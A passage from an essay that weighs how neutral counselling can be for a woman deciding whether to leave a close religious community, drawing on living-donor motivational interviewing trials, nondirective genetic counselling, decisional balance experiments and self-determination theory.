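| She is leaning away from donating or has changed her mind | Leaves equipoise and uses the same method to strengthen her commitment to not donating |
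| She is genuinely uncertain | Stays in equipoise and explores both sides with a decisional balance |

The call ends with a plan. A donor with lingering doubts might arrange to ask the surgeon a question or talk to someone who has already donated, while a donor who has changed her mind plans how to withdraw. In the second call the counsellor asks how the plan went and helps her revise it. She then sorts cards that each name a value, and they discuss how donating or not donating would fit the values she puts first. He ends by affirming her courage in carrying out her decision, whichever it is.

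Equipoise lasts only until the donor leans one way, and the counsellor has to judge when that has happened. If he mistakes real uncertainty for a few last doubts, he will spend the rest of the call pushing her towards surgery.

The same mistake would be easy to make with Dana, whose preference may change from week to week. Suppose that 100 people like her lean towards leaving in four weeks out of ten and towards staying in the other six (invented figures). If a counsellor phones each of them once and helps her commit to whatever she favours that week, about 40 will leave the community. If 40 would have left anyway, his help has a neutral effect, even though each person's result depended on the week he phoned. If he spoke to each of them again some weeks later, he might notice that her preference had changed.

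Zuckoff and Dew's sessions also aim to reduce ambivalence. That aim is neutral between donating and withdrawing, but it treats remaining undecided as a problem. Donors have to decide before the surgery. Dana has no such deadline and could reasonably put off her decision for a year.

### The trial with living donors

In *Prevention of Poor Psychosocial Outcomes in Living Kidney and Liver Donors*, Dew, DiMartini and colleagues (2013) tested the sessions in a randomised trial at one centre. They screened 184 prospective donors, found 131 with residual ambivalence, and assigned 113 of these to one of three arms: the two motivational sessions, two telephone sessions about healthy living, or standard care alone. They included the healthy-living arm to check whether two calls from an attentive person would help regardless of topic.

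Donors with only slight doubts could take part in the trial. Its registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Brief Intervention to Prevent Poor Psychosocial Outcomes in Living Donors*, lists the threshold as 1 point on Simmons's scale, which runs to 21. This low threshold helps explain why 71% of those screened counted as ambivalent.

The table gives the differences that favoured the motivational sessions. The researchers measured ambivalence before surgery and the other outcomes up to three months after it.

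| Outcome in the motivational group | p |
|---|---|
| Greatest fall in ambivalence | .050 |
| Fewer physical symptoms | .038 |
| Less fatigue | .021 |
| Less pain | .016 |
| Shorter recovery | .041 |
| Fewer unexpected medical problems | .023 |
| Less anxiety | .046 |
| Fewer unexpected family problems | .045 |

The groups did not differ in depression, feelings about the donation or the quality of family relationships. An independent appraisal, Transplant Trial Watch's *Preventive intervention for living donor psychosocial outcomes*, adds that the motivational group had fewer depressive symptoms at six weeks but not at three months. The advantages in physical symptoms, recovery and anxiety appeared only at three months.

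These results are encouraging but tentative. Dew and colleagues report p-values but no effect sizes in their abstract, so recovery could have been shorter by two days or two weeks. Transplant Trial Watch lists eleven outcomes measured after surgery. If the sessions had no effect, we would still expect about one significant result in every two such trials (11 × 0.05 = 0.55). Seven of the eleven were significant, which would be impressive if the outcomes were independent. But a donor in pain also tires easily and recovers slowly, so one chance difference between the groups could affect several outcomes. None of the results would pass a strict correction for eleven tests, which requires a p-value below about .0045.

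The donors also knew which kind of call they had received, and they rated many of the outcomes themselves. 2 Minute Medicine's *living donor outcomes improved by motivational interviewing*, a summary for doctors, lists further limits: a small sample, a single hospital, a short follow-up and no measurement of psychosocial outcomes before surgery.

According to 2 Minute Medicine, three people changed their minds about donating, all in the motivational group. If the three groups were about equal in size, that is 3 of roughly 38 people, or 8%, compared with none of about 75 in the other two groups. If the sessions had no effect, all three withdrawals would fall in the motivational group about one time in 27 (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3). The sessions may have caused some withdrawals, but three people are too few to be sure.

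2 Minute Medicine takes the withdrawals as a sign that the sessions helped people with an important decision. That may be right, but the sessions may also have talked someone out of a donation she would have been proud of. Most of the trial's outcomes cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because someone who kept her kidney has no recovery time to report. Simmons's questions do not help much either, because a woman who has calmly decided not to donate might still say she would be relieved if the doctors turned her down, and that answer would count as ambivalence.

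Even with a neutral aim, the counsellors could have produced a one-sided effect. Everyone in the trial had already agreed to donate and nobody in the other two arms withdrew, so the sessions could add withdrawals but not prevent any. In a group like Dana's, by contrast, some members would leave and some would stay even without help, so a conversation could shift the numbers either way.

### How directive genetic counsellors are

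Genetic counsellors have been trying for decades to keep a neutral aim in their everyday work. They help people who may carry or pass on an inherited condition decide, for example, whether to take a test or continue a pregnancy. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* traces the principle of nondirectiveness to the United States at the end of the 1960s. The profession wanted to protect patients' choices and to distance itself from paternalistic medicine and eugenics. Switzerland has put nondirectiveness into law.

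Wertz and Fletcher (1988), in *Attitudes of genetic counselors*, surveyed medical geneticists in 18 countries. Of the 677 who replied (64% of those asked), 92% to 94% considered nondirective approaches appropriate.

What people approve of in a questionnaire may differ from what they do in a consultation. Michie, Bron and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling*, therefore rated transcripts of real consultations, and compared the ratings with how directive the counsellors and their clients thought the conversation had been. They counted three kinds of statement as directive, all concerning the client's behaviour, thoughts or emotions. With Dana, these might be:

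- Advice: "I'd wait until after your cousin's wedding."
- Evaluation: "That's a very healthy way to look at it."
- Selective reinforcement: "Yes, go on" whenever she mentions her doubts, and silence when she mentions her grandmother.

The consultations were not uniformly nondirective. The third category is the kind of selective response that Truax looked for in Rogers's sessions, and a counsellor can easily do it without noticing. Advice and evaluation are easier to notice, so counsellors trained to avoid them would probably catch themselves.

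Counting such statements still measures steering only roughly. "Try to get some sleep before you talk to your father" is advice, but it has little to do with whether Dana leaves. A counsellor could also avoid all three kinds of statement and still steer her by describing the drawbacks of leaving in detail and those of staying in one sentence. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* cites research showing that the way a practitioner frames information can unintentionally steer a decision. It also mentions doubts that a practitioner and a client can ever talk as equals, and reports from midwives and obstetricians who had lapsed into directing patients, partly because patients asked them to.

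Later work helps explain why counsellors become directive, but it relies on what professionals say about themselves. In *‘It’s a nightmare’*, German and Swiss experts say that parents deciding whether their child should have genome-wide sequencing often ask, "What would you do?" Some experts never answer, while others do if the parents seem helpless or are short of time. Several give other parents' choices as an example, which avoids stating an opinion but may have much the same influence. If Dana asks and is told that "most people in your position leave in the end", she has received a recommendation, probably one based on people who joined support groups for former members.

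Some counsellors deliberately depart from the principle. *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China* quotes a participant in a training course who told patients they would do better not to raise a child with a disability, because families there get too little public support. Trainees on the course wanted guidance when they played the patient but were reluctant to give it as the doctor. A counsellor who is sure that Dana will be poor and lonely outside, or stifled inside, could use similar reasoning to that participant's to justify pushing her to stay or leave.

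These interviews suggest that a counsellor can believe in the principle and still knowingly break it for what he thinks are good reasons. They don't show how often counsellors steer.

### Two meanings of nondirectiveness

Counsellors also disagree about what the principle requires. In *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, 31 Polish clinical geneticists wrote their own definitions of it. Twenty-one mentioned giving full and true information, 21 said the counsellor should have no impact on the patient's decision, and 17 mentioned enabling the patient to decide independently. Full information often affects the decision, so a counsellor may be unable to meet the first two requirements at once. Some of the answers about having no impact describe good conduct, such as not imposing an opinion, which is closer to neutral procedure than to neutral effect.

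According to *Nondirectiveness and genetic counseling*, human geneticists adopted the term "nondirectiveness" without acknowledging how client-centred therapists had since developed the idea, and the goals of genetic counselling often remained undefined.

Nondirectiveness can mean leaving a person's choice alone or helping her reach a decision that is really her own, and in living organ donation the two can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a "black sheep" donor hopes that donating will make her family forgive her. A counsellor who leaves her choice alone notes that she has consented and wishes her well. A counsellor who wants the decision to be her own asks whether her family would in fact forgive her and what she would do if they didn't, and she may withdraw as a result. Both counsellors could call themselves nondirective, so neither can work out what to do from that word alone.

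Transplant teams also have duties that no purely neutral person could carry out. An article on a BMJ blog argues that they must help prospective donors deal with their vulnerabilities, and disqualify those who can't in order to protect them. A team's hopes can also affect how it describes the choice. In Columbia Surgery's *Why People Donate a Kidney*, an interviewee who studies donors' motives says his team does not try to convince anyone, but wants to learn how to present the choice "so more people say yes if it's right for them." A team in equipoise would be just as interested in helping more people say no if it's wrong for them, though he may well be sincere about the condition he attaches.

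One can reply that the counsellor needs to be neutral only about what the donor decides, not about how she decides. He can insist that she has accurate information, enough time and a private place to talk, and still welcome either answer. The programme can also have different people counsel donors and decide who may donate. Zuckoff and Dew separate these jobs by promising that nothing said on the phone will reach the transplant team, which decides who may donate.

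Even with the jobs divided, the counsellor's questions about how the donor decides can push her towards one choice. Pressure on donors mostly comes from people who want them to donate, so a counsellor who asks about pressure will tend to produce more withdrawals. He can accept that, since he is protecting people who agreed only under family pressure, but he can then no longer claim that his help doesn't affect how many people donate.

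### From donors to Dana

The pressure on Dana is more symmetrical, because her mother and her friends outside the community may push her in opposite directions. A counsellor can ask what each of them hopes for and what Dana would want if her choice would disappoint nobody. If he asks only about her mother, he treats Dana's love for her family as interference while accepting her friends' encouragement as good sense.

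As in the donor sessions, he can also promise that neither her family nor anyone outside will hear what she says, and set a goal that staying, leaving or a compromise would satisfy. The card sort from those sessions would suit her too, provided the cards include loyalty and tradition alongside honesty and independence. Like Simmons's drifting donors, Dana could drift out of the community by missing one service after another, or drift into a marriage inside it, without ever feeling that she had chosen.

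A donor can withdraw until the operation but cannot undo it afterwards, whereas Dana can suffer lasting losses whether she leaves or stays. If she leaves, she may be able to return, though perhaps not to the same job or the same trust. If she stays, she can still leave later, though she would probably lose more by doing so.

The largest difference is that the donors had already decided. Doctors had examined them, the programme had approved them, and most presumably needed only the first path in the table, on which the counsellor leaves equipoise and strengthens the donor's existing choice. The trial's benefits are therefore better evidence for motivational interviewing after a decision than for neutrality before one. Dana has not decided, so Zuckoff and Dew's counsellor would keep her on the third path and use a decisional balance. The trial offers little evidence about that path because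 the transplant programme disqualifies people as uncertain as she is.

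## The decisional balance: weighing both sides and what it does

A client can work through a decisional balance with a counsellor or alone on paper. It is as close to neutral as a counselling procedure gets, because it gives both sides equal attention. In experiments, however, completing one made undecided people less committed to the goal they were weighing, and made people who had already chosen the goal more committed to it.

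### From Franklin's two columns to sixteen cells

In 1772 Joseph Priestley, a chemist and minister in Leeds, asked his friend Benjamin Franklin for advice about a job offer that would take him away from his congregation. Franklin described his own method for making decisions, without recommending a choice. He would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, one for and one against, and spend three or four days noting reasons as they occurred to him. Then he estimated their weights. If a reason for seemed equal to a reason against, he struck out both, and if one reason for seemed equal to two against, he struck out all three. He could then see from the remaining reasons where the balance lay. If he thought of nothing new in another day or two, he decided.

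Franklin took several days because he thought decisions are hard when we can't keep all the reasons in mind at once. A person thinks of one set of reasons, then another, and their inclination changes each time. Dana may think only of her family after a holiday dinner, and of her doubts after a service. If she writes her list in one sitting, it will mostly reflect her mood that day.

Franklin later called the method "Moral Algebra" and wrote that a man using it might judge his own situation better than anyone else could.

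The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann turned the idea into a counselling procedure in their book *Decision Making* (1977). They wanted to spare people regret after important decisions, and thought a thorough and unbiased look at both sides mattered most for this. In their procedure, the counsellor explores every part of the table equally and does not try to influence the choice.

Janis and Mann divided the consequences of each option in three ways: gains or losses, practical or moral, and for the person herself or for others. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells for each option, or 16 for two options. The University of Udine's *Personal Balance-Sheet* lists money, possessions and health as examples of the practical kind, and approval, confidence, self-image and reputation as examples of the other, which is emotional as well as moral. Dana's table might look like this:

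| | Gains of leaving | Losses of leaving | Gains of staying | Losses of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical, for Dana | Choice of work | Housing | Time to save money | Another year without studying |
| Practical, for others | A cousin could have her job | The shop loses an experienced worker | Her grandmother has help at home | The shop keeps a worker who wants to be elsewhere |
| Moral or emotional, for Dana | Honesty about belief | Contact with parents | She keeps a promise to her grandmother | She says prayers she doesn't mean |
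| Moral or emotional, for others | A doubting friend feels less alone | Her parents grieve and feel ashamed | Her mother has all her children at the holidays | Her sisters don't know what she really thinks |

Most counsellors now use a smaller table with four cells for the advantages and disadvantages of changing and of staying the same. It came out of measurement research by Velicer and colleagues, who in 1985 analysed smokers' answers to questions based on the larger table and found that the answers fell into two groups, pros and cons. According to the University of Rhode Island, these two scales became central to the transtheoretical model, a theory that people change in stages. The balance of pros and cons differs from stage to stage, so researchers can use it to estimate how ready someone is to quit smoking.

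Two scales may be enough to measure a smoker's readiness, but Dana is trying to understand her own reasons. She could include her mother's grief in the four-cell table, but nothing there prompts her to, and she might list only what would happen to herself. She might also list "housing" and "contact with parents" together as if they were the same kind of loss. The larger table separates them. She could solve the housing problem with a deposit and a spare room, but money wouldn't restore her parents' trust.

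The larger table is slanted too. Half of its cells concern other people, which may be too many for someone who has always put her family's wishes before her own, but about right for someone who cannot think of her own good apart from theirs. Having sixteen cells to fill also encourages padding. The fact that her cousin could have her job is hardly a reason to leave, but it takes up as much space in the table as her honesty.

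Both versions also omit compromises between staying and leaving unless someone adds them. The Udine sheet has a row for each option and allows for further rows, so Dana could add "wait a year" or "come to family dinners but stop attending services". Filling in eight more cells for each new option is tedious, but without the compromises she can use the table only to choose between the two extremes.

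### Adding up Dana's reasons

Suppose Dana picks the four considerations that matter most to her and gives each a weight from 0 to 10.

| Gains of leaving | Weight | Losses of leaving | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about belief | 9 | Contact with parents | 10 |
| Choice of work | 6 | Housing | 4 |
| Total | 15 | Total | 14 |

The balance is 15 − 14 = +1, very slightly in favour of leaving.

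The four-cell form also has a cell for what she would gain by staying. She naturally writes "keep contact with parents" and gives it a 10. The balance is now 1 − 10 = −9, strongly in favour of staying, although she has learned nothing new. She has counted contact with her parents twice, once as a loss from leaving and once as a gain from staying.

If she goes on restating the other three in the same way, the total keeps swinging:

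| What Dana adds | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| The first four entries | | +1 |
| "Keep contact with parents", a gain of staying | −10 | −9 |
| "Go on hiding what I believe", a loss of staying | +9 | 0 |
| "Go on working in the shop", a loss of staying | +6 | +6 |
| "Keep my home", a gain of staying | −4 | +2 |

Once she has entered every item twice, the balance doubles to 2 × (15 − 14) = +2 and still points the same way. Double counting can distort the result only if she repeats some items and not others, as most people would, since nobody fills in a table perfectly evenly. A counsellor can cause this unintentionally by asking "Is there anything else good about staying?" once more than he asks the same about leaving.

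The simplest remedy is to enter each consideration once. Before adding a new one, Dana can ask whether it would still matter if the earlier entry disappeared. "Keep contact with parents" is a repetition, because it would no longer be a reason to stay if she could keep in contact with them after leaving. Her parents' shame in front of their neighbours might remain even if they still spoke to her, so that is a separate entry. In the sixteen-cell table, "honesty about belief" and "she says prayers she doesn't mean" are largely the same reason, which is easy to miss because they are in different columns.

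Even in a table without repetitions, small changes in the weights can reverse the result. If Dana lowers the weight of honesty from 9 to 7 after a pleasant week at home, the balance falls from +1 to −1, which favours staying. If each of her four weights could be wrong by one point, the true balance could be anywhere from −3 to +5. She can't know whether honesty should be a 9 or an 8, so she learns from a total of +1 only that the choice is close, which she already knew.

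The weights also include unstated guesses about what will happen. She gave contact with her parents a 10 as if leaving would certainly end it. If she thinks there is an even chance they would keep seeing her, she might count it as 5, which raises the balance to +6. Refining her feelings about honesty would probably change the balance much less. She could reduce the uncertainty about her parents by finding out how other families in the community have treated members who left.

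Adding up the weights also assumes that a large enough gain can make up for any loss. Dana might refuse any arrangement in which she never sees her parents, however good the job, and then no total can represent her view. The Udine sheet leaves the final choice to judgement rather than calculation. The total is probably most useful to Dana for showing which entries decide the result, so that she knows what to think about next.

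### Trials with drinkers and exercisers

Researchers have mostly tested the decisional balance as a way to make people change, which Janis and Mann did not design it to do. *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?* (Miller, 2013) summarises a review by Miller and Gary Rose, who looked for every study up to the end of 2012 that had measured behaviour after a decisional balance. Among people who had not yet decided to change, they found either no benefit or weaker commitment, with one exception.

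Collins and Carey (2005) ran the most straightforward test, reported in *Lack of Effect for Decisional Balance as a Brief Motivational Intervention*. They randomly assigned 131 college students with risky drinking habits to a 30-minute decisional balance in person, a written one, or an assessment only. Neither version had any effect on drinking after two weeks or six months. Miller (2012), in *MI and Psychotherapy*, notes that the groups that did the exercise appeared to do slightly worse than the assessment-only group, though none of the differences was significant.

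Carey and colleagues (2006) tested adding a decisional balance to motivational interviewing in a trial of 509 heavy-drinking students. Motivational interviewing alone reduced drinking compared with the control groups, but with the balance added, it did no better than the controls. Carey and colleagues suspected that the exercise had reminded students of what they enjoyed about drinking. These comparisons with the controls are weaker evidence of harm than a direct difference between the two versions would be, but the explanation is plausible because the exercise asks students to think of good things about drinking.

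*Reducing heavy drinking in college males with the decisional balance* (LaBrie, Pedersen and colleagues, 2006) is the exception. The researchers asked college men who drank often and were sexually active to weigh the pros and cons of drinking. Over the next month, the men drank on fewer days and drank less each time. Their sexual behaviour, which the exercise had not covered, stayed the same, so a general wish to be healthier or to please the researchers is less likely to explain the drop in drinking. LaBrie and colleagues concluded that the decisional balance could work as a brief treatment by itself.

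Miller and Rose disagree because of what happened after the men had listed both sides. The interviewer picked out each man's most important reasons for drinking less, asked him to say more about them and reflected his answers. Miller and Rose regard that part as motivational interviewing and credit it with the result. They may be right, but we can't tell from the study, because every man who weighed both sides also had the one-sided discussion that followed.

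The dispute matters for Dana because a session like LaBrie's would look balanced to her, since she would have written down reasons on both sides herself. But if the counsellor then spent twenty minutes on her strongest reasons for leaving, or for staying, the page would have introduced a persuasive conversation. Miller describes a related technique, the "running head start", for clients who offer no reasons to change. The counsellor first asks what is good about the present situation, to make the client less defensive, and then asks about the less good things, which he wanted to discuss from the start.

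Other studies in the review had similar results but are harder to interpret. Matzger and colleagues (2005) followed 659 problem drinkers who were drinking less a year after treatment. Miller (2012) reports that those who said they had weighed the pros and cons had more than double the risk of relapse over the next few years. But nobody assigned them to do this, and drinkers who are still weighing pros and cons may just be less sure about staying sober. Magill, Stout and Apodaca (2013) analysed therapy sessions from a large American alcohol trial and found that outpatients whose therapists explored ambivalence more went on to drink more heavily. This finding has the same problem, because therapists presumably spend more time on ambivalence with clients who are more ambivalent.

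Prestwich and colleagues (2003) ran an experiment with 86 university staff and students who wanted to exercise more. A decisional balance helped them only when they also made a specific plan for when and where they would exercise.

One meta-analysis of programmes for student drinkers found smaller effects when the programmes included a decisional balance, and another found larger effects. Miller and Rose give little weight to the second, because two of its twelve studies had not used a decisional balance and nine others could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the programme. After Miller and Rose's search ended, researchers still expected the exercise to reduce drinking. In a 2013 thesis, *Decisional Balance*, Foster set out to test it on heavy-drinking undergraduates, with a control group. Foster predicted that it would work, that its effect would depend on each student's initial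 balance of pros and cons, and that weighting the reasons by importance would predict drinking better than counting them.

Miller invented motivational interviewing, so he had a stake in how its main rival performed. He and Rose also call the decisional balance "detrimental" when it weakens commitment to change, which makes sense if the change is to drink less. If Dana became less committed to leaving, or to going back to weekly services, we would need to know much more about her before calling that harm.

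### Before and after a decision

*Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment* (Nenkov and Gollwitzer, 2012) provides Miller and Rose's best evidence for opposite effects. Its four experiments compared people who were still considering a goal with people who had already chosen one.

In the first experiment, 58 students each named a personal goal. Half were randomly assigned to name something they were undecided about, in the form "Should I do X or not?", and half to name something they had already decided to do. They rated their commitment, listed the immediate and delayed consequences, good and bad, of pursuing the goal and of not pursuing it, and then rated their commitment again. The second experiment repeated this with 118 students and also asked how likely each consequence was.

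In the third experiment, the researchers told 87 adults that there were two kinds of concentration task. Some chose one, and the researchers told the others to keep an open mind until they had tried both. Everyone wrote down the consequences that came to mind and then worked on the same 20 very hard anagrams for as long as they liked. In the fourth experiment, some of the 87 students weighed improving their time management, which nearly all students in an earlier survey had decided to do. The others weighed improving their creativity, which most students in the survey had not decided about. The next day the researchers emailed each student a link to a website with advice on the goal they had weighed.

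| Experiment | Measure | Already decided | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commitment before and after weighing, scale of 1 to 7 | 6.1 → 6.6 | 5.7 → 5.2 |
| 2 | Commitment before and after weighing, scale of 1 to 9 | 7.6 → 7.9 | 7.1 → 6.8 |
| 3 | Average time spent on the anagrams | 911 seconds | 314 seconds |
| 4 | Visited the website | 28% (13 people) | 9% (4 people) |

The explanation comes from mindset theory. According to Gollwitzer and Keller's *Mindset Theory* (2016), people who are still choosing between goals are open to all kinds of information, weigh pros and cons equally and judge realistically how hard a goal would be. Once they have decided, they plan when, where and how to act. Nenkov and Gollwitzer argue that a list of drawbacks threatens people who have already decided, who then defend their decision by dwelling on its advantages.

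The likelihood ratings in the second experiment fit this account. Decided students thought the advantages of their goal were 80% likely on average, compared with 64% among undecided students. The two groups rated the disadvantages almost the same, at 66% and 65%. Applied to Dana's weights, these figures show how much a decision can tilt a table without changing a single entry:

Undecided: (15 × 0.64) − (14 × 0.65) = 9.6 − 9.1 = +0.5

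Decided to leave: (15 × 0.80) − (14 × 0.66) = 12.0 − 9.2 = +2.8

If she had decided to stay, the same optimism would presumably attach to the advantages of staying.

The third experiment fits the theory less well. Decided people listed more advantages than disadvantages (1.03 against 0.61 on average), as predicted. But undecided people were not even-handed either, listing nearly three disadvantages for every advantage (1.14 against 0.40). Weighing may have weakened their commitment because disadvantages came to mind more easily than advantages, not because they had looked at both sides fairly. If that also happens with Dana, her lists for leaving and for recommitting to the community will both be mostly disadvantages unless someone asks about the advantages too.

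All four experiments lacked a control group that did not weigh pros and cons. In the first two, the ratings of the decided and undecided students moved apart. Chance fluctuations would normally bring high and low groups closer together, so something did happen between the two ratings, but a few minutes of any kind of thinking about the goal could have had this effect. The third and fourth compared decided with undecided people only after both had done the exercise, and people who have chosen a task would probably persist longer at it anyway. In the fourth, the two groups also considered different goals, and a busy student may have more use for advice on time management than on creativity.

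The evidence is better for people who have already decided. Nigg, Courneya and Estabrooks (1997) telephoned members of a fitness centre and discussed with some of them the pros and cons of continuing to attend. Others had a similar call about smoking, and a third group had no such exercise. Those who had weighed up attending kept up their attendance better than either of the other groups. Two earlier studies by Janis and his colleagues, on exercise and weight loss, found similar effects.

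A trial with proper control groups supports the strengthening effect, but there is less support for the weakening effect. Collins and Carey found no effect in the comparable trial with people who had not decided to change, and commitment fell by half a point or less in Nenkov and Gollwitzer's experiments. It seems safer to say that a decisional balance will not move undecided people towards a change and may hold them back a little.

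### What weighing might do to Dana

If these results carry over, an undecided Dana who weighs the pros and cons of leaving will become slightly less committed to leaving. Weighing a wholehearted return to the community should likewise make her slightly less committed to that. She would then continue as before, attending services and keeping her doubts to herself. To an outside observer, the exercise would seem to have persuaded her to stay.

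The balance would then favour a person's current situation, whether or not they are a member. A man who left two years ago and is wondering whether to go back would become less committed to returning. A helper who gave the same table to him and to a member considering leaving would be treating them equally, but would also make each of them a little more likely to stay where they are.

The exercise would have the opposite effect on people who have already decided. If Dana has made up her mind to leave or to stay and fills in the table to check, she will probably become surer of her choice. Nenkov and Gollwitzer recommend the exercise to strengthen commitment, but warn that stronger commitment is only useful if the goal is worth pursuing. Miller warns instead that listing the drawbacks could undo a shaky decision.

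The two effects can cancel out and make the help look neutral. Suppose 100 people in Dana's community are thinking about leaving, of whom 50 are undecided and 50 have decided to go.

| | Leave within a year without help | Leave within a year after a decisional balance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 undecided people | 15 | 10 |
| 50 people who have decided to leave | 30 | 35 |
| All 100 | 45 | 45 |

The help passes the test of neutral effect because 45 people leave with or without it. But it keeps five undecided people in the community for at least another year and hurries five others out. A trial that compared only the totals would show no effect.

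A counsellor could therefore ask Dana how close she is to a decision before using the table. Nenkov and Gollwitzer used a scale from 1 (far from a decision) to 13 (past it). In their first experiment, the undecided students averaged 7.2 and the decided ones 10.6, so even the undecided were about halfway along the scale. If Dana says 11, he can tell her that weighing both sides may mostly reinforce what she has already chosen, and ask whether she wants that.

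Dana may not fit either group. Nenkov and Gollwitzer mention research by Gagné and Lydon on people who were undecided about a goal that affected a relationship they were committed to. Weighing the goal led some of them to defend the relationship, much as decided people defend their goals. Dana is undecided about leaving but has never doubted that she loves her family. A list of what is wrong with her life there could make her defend it, and she might become more attached to the community than an undecided person in the experiments would be.

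Holding her back a little may be good for her. Nenkov and Gollwitzer cite studies in which people who were deliberating had a more realistic sense of their control over events and predicted more accurately whether their romantic relationships would last. Someone about to risk her housing and her parents' company could benefit from that realism. But the pause could harm her if she was about to make a change she had put off for years out of fear.

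Janis and Mann would have judged the decisional balance by whether it spared people regret. Miller found "curiously little experimental evidence" that it reduces regret or helps people reach a choice at all. He still recommends it to counsellors in equipoise, because it keeps them from favouring one side. His 2012 paper gives examples of decisions that call for this neutrality, including whether to have children, stay in a marriage or enter the ministry. Avoiding bias is a good reason for counsellors to use the exercise, but it concerns their conduct and not what happens to the person deciding.

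All of these studies concern drinking, exercise, weight or personal goals. In Nenkov and Gollwitzer's experiments, the decisions closest to Dana's were interpersonal ones, such as whether to break up with a partner. These made up 8% of the goals in the first experiment and 6% in the second, or about a dozen students in all. Anyone planning to offer the decisional balance to people like Dana should search for a trial with members of close religious or family communities before relying on these results. In a useful trial, researchers would record how close each person was to deciding, randomly assign some to fill in the table and others to wait, and ask everyone several years later where they were living, whom they still saw and whether they regretted their decision.

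## Autonomy-supportive questions and information

A decisional balance records Dana's reasons and how much weight she gives them, but not whether she accepts them as her own. She might write "my mother would be hurt" because she loves her mother, or because people have told her since childhood that only a bad daughter leaves. Self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, distinguishes between these kinds of motives. According to the theory, everyone needs autonomy (acting willingly, for reasons they endorse), competence (being effective at what they do) and relatedness (feeling close to and accepted by others). *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) contrasts supporting someone's autonomy, which promotes choice, with controlling them by pressing them toward a specific outcome.

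### Whose reasons they are

Researchers measure how autonomous a person's motivation is by asking her to rate several kinds of reason for doing something. *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism* (Chirkov, 2008) describes four kinds, from least to most autonomous. Dana could have any of these kinds of reason for staying or for leaving.

| Kind of reason | For staying | For leaving |
|---|---|---|
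| External: rewards or punishments | "My uncle would sack me if I left." | "My new friends will drop me if I don't go through with it." |
| Introjected: approval or guilt | "I'd feel like a bad daughter." | "I'd feel like a coward if I stayed." |
| Identified: it matters to her | "I want my children to know their grandparents." | "I want to be honest about what I believe." |
| Integrated: she has thought it through and fully chosen it | "I've questioned this life, and it's mine." | "I've questioned this life, and it isn't mine." |

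The Self-Regulation Questionnaires turn such ratings into an index of relative autonomy, which gives more weight to the more autonomous reasons. A common formula is:

relative autonomy = (2 × integrated) + identified − introjected − (2 × external)

Suppose Dana rates her reasons from 1 to 5 (invented figures). For staying, she rates integrated reasons 4, identified 5, introjected 3 and external 2, so the index is 8 + 5 − 3 − 4 = +6. For leaving, her ratings in the same order are 2, 3, 4 and 4, so the index is 4 + 3 − 4 − 8 = −5. Dana would be staying mainly out of loyalty she endorses, whereas if she left, it would be under pressure from her new friends. Her cousin might have the opposite scores.

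Neither of them can use the index to decide what to do. A woman who stays for another year because she would otherwise lose her home has a very good reason, but it is external, so the formula lowers her score.

### Autonomy and independence

Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024), in *Autonomy in adolescence*, explain that psychologists first understood adolescents' autonomy as independence, an idea from Peter Blos's theory of how young people separate from their parents. After a long dispute about detachment, psychologists saw that they needed a second concept, acting of one's own free will. Dana, for example, can willingly depend on her family for work, meals and advice. In a later chapter, Chirkov writes that autonomous people may reflect on their community's practices and either accept or reject them, and that those who accept them are among the community's main supporters.

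In *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues tested whether autonomy in this sense benefits people only in individualist countries. They asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed, or would follow, various cultural practices. The practices were individualist or collectivist, and either horizontal (between equals) or vertical (involving competition or putting the group first). In all four countries, people with more autonomous reasons had higher well-being.

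Chirkov later combined these results with data from Brazil and Canada, for a total of 828 students. The table gives their average index of relative autonomy, with an example of each kind of practice.

| Country | Having an identity of one's own (horizontal individualism) | Keeping harmony in a group (horizontal collectivism) | Competing with others (vertical individualism) | Sacrificing self-interest for the group (vertical collectivism) |
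|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6.11 | 6.05 | 3.56 | 5.12 |
| Canada | 3.86 | 4.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| South Korea | 5.48 | 4.47 | 1.78 | 1.17 |
| Russia | 5.18 | 4.13 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| Turkey | 5.41 | 5.44 | 3.81 | 2.30 |
| United States | 4.62 | 3.65 | 0.69 | −0.71 |

Turkish students had equally autonomous reasons for keeping the peace in a group and for having an identity of their own. American students' reasons for competing were only slightly more autonomous than pressured, although outsiders think of competition as typically American.

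In every country, the vertical practices scored lower than the horizontal ones. This is weak evidence that members of a strict community, which asks for obedience and sacrifice, mostly comply under pressure. The Brazilian students' score for sacrifice was higher than the Canadians' or Americans' score for any practice. Averages are also a poor guide to one woman's reasons for complying, but a counsellor can ask her about them.

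Critics regard the theory as individualist. As Chirkov recounts, Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama treat a person's sense of agency as a product of her culture. Joan Miller argues that in some societies, people who are controlled may be satisfied and do well. Chirkov also cites Rudy and Grusec for the view that supporting autonomy may harm people's development in cultures that value conformity and obedience.

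The evidence counts against that last claim, at least for students. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) surveyed 264 Russian and American high-school students. The Russians saw their parents and teachers as more controlling than the Americans did, but parents' support for autonomy predicted well-being in both groups (β = 0.39, so one standard deviation more support went with about 0.39 standard deviations more well-being). The figures for university students were similar, at 0.36 in Brazil and 0.35 in Canada. Teachers' support was a weaker predictor, and it was not statistically significant among the Russian and American students. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013) compared the two meanings of autonomy among Chinese adolescents and found that the associations they measured did not depend on how collectivist an adolescent was.

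Another part of the criticism is harder to test. Even if people everywhere feel better when they endorse what they do, Dana's community may teach that a duty binds her whether or not she endorses it, and correlations with well-being can't refute that. A counsellor who uses this technique takes no side on whether she should leave, but he does assume that the decision is hers. Someone taught from childhood to want what the community wants might also score high on the index, and the questionnaire doesn't measure whether she would have wanted it without that teaching.

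### How a counsellor supports autonomy

Reeve (2009) contrasts controlling teachers with teachers who support autonomy. A counsellor could adapt the supportive behaviour for Dana as follows.

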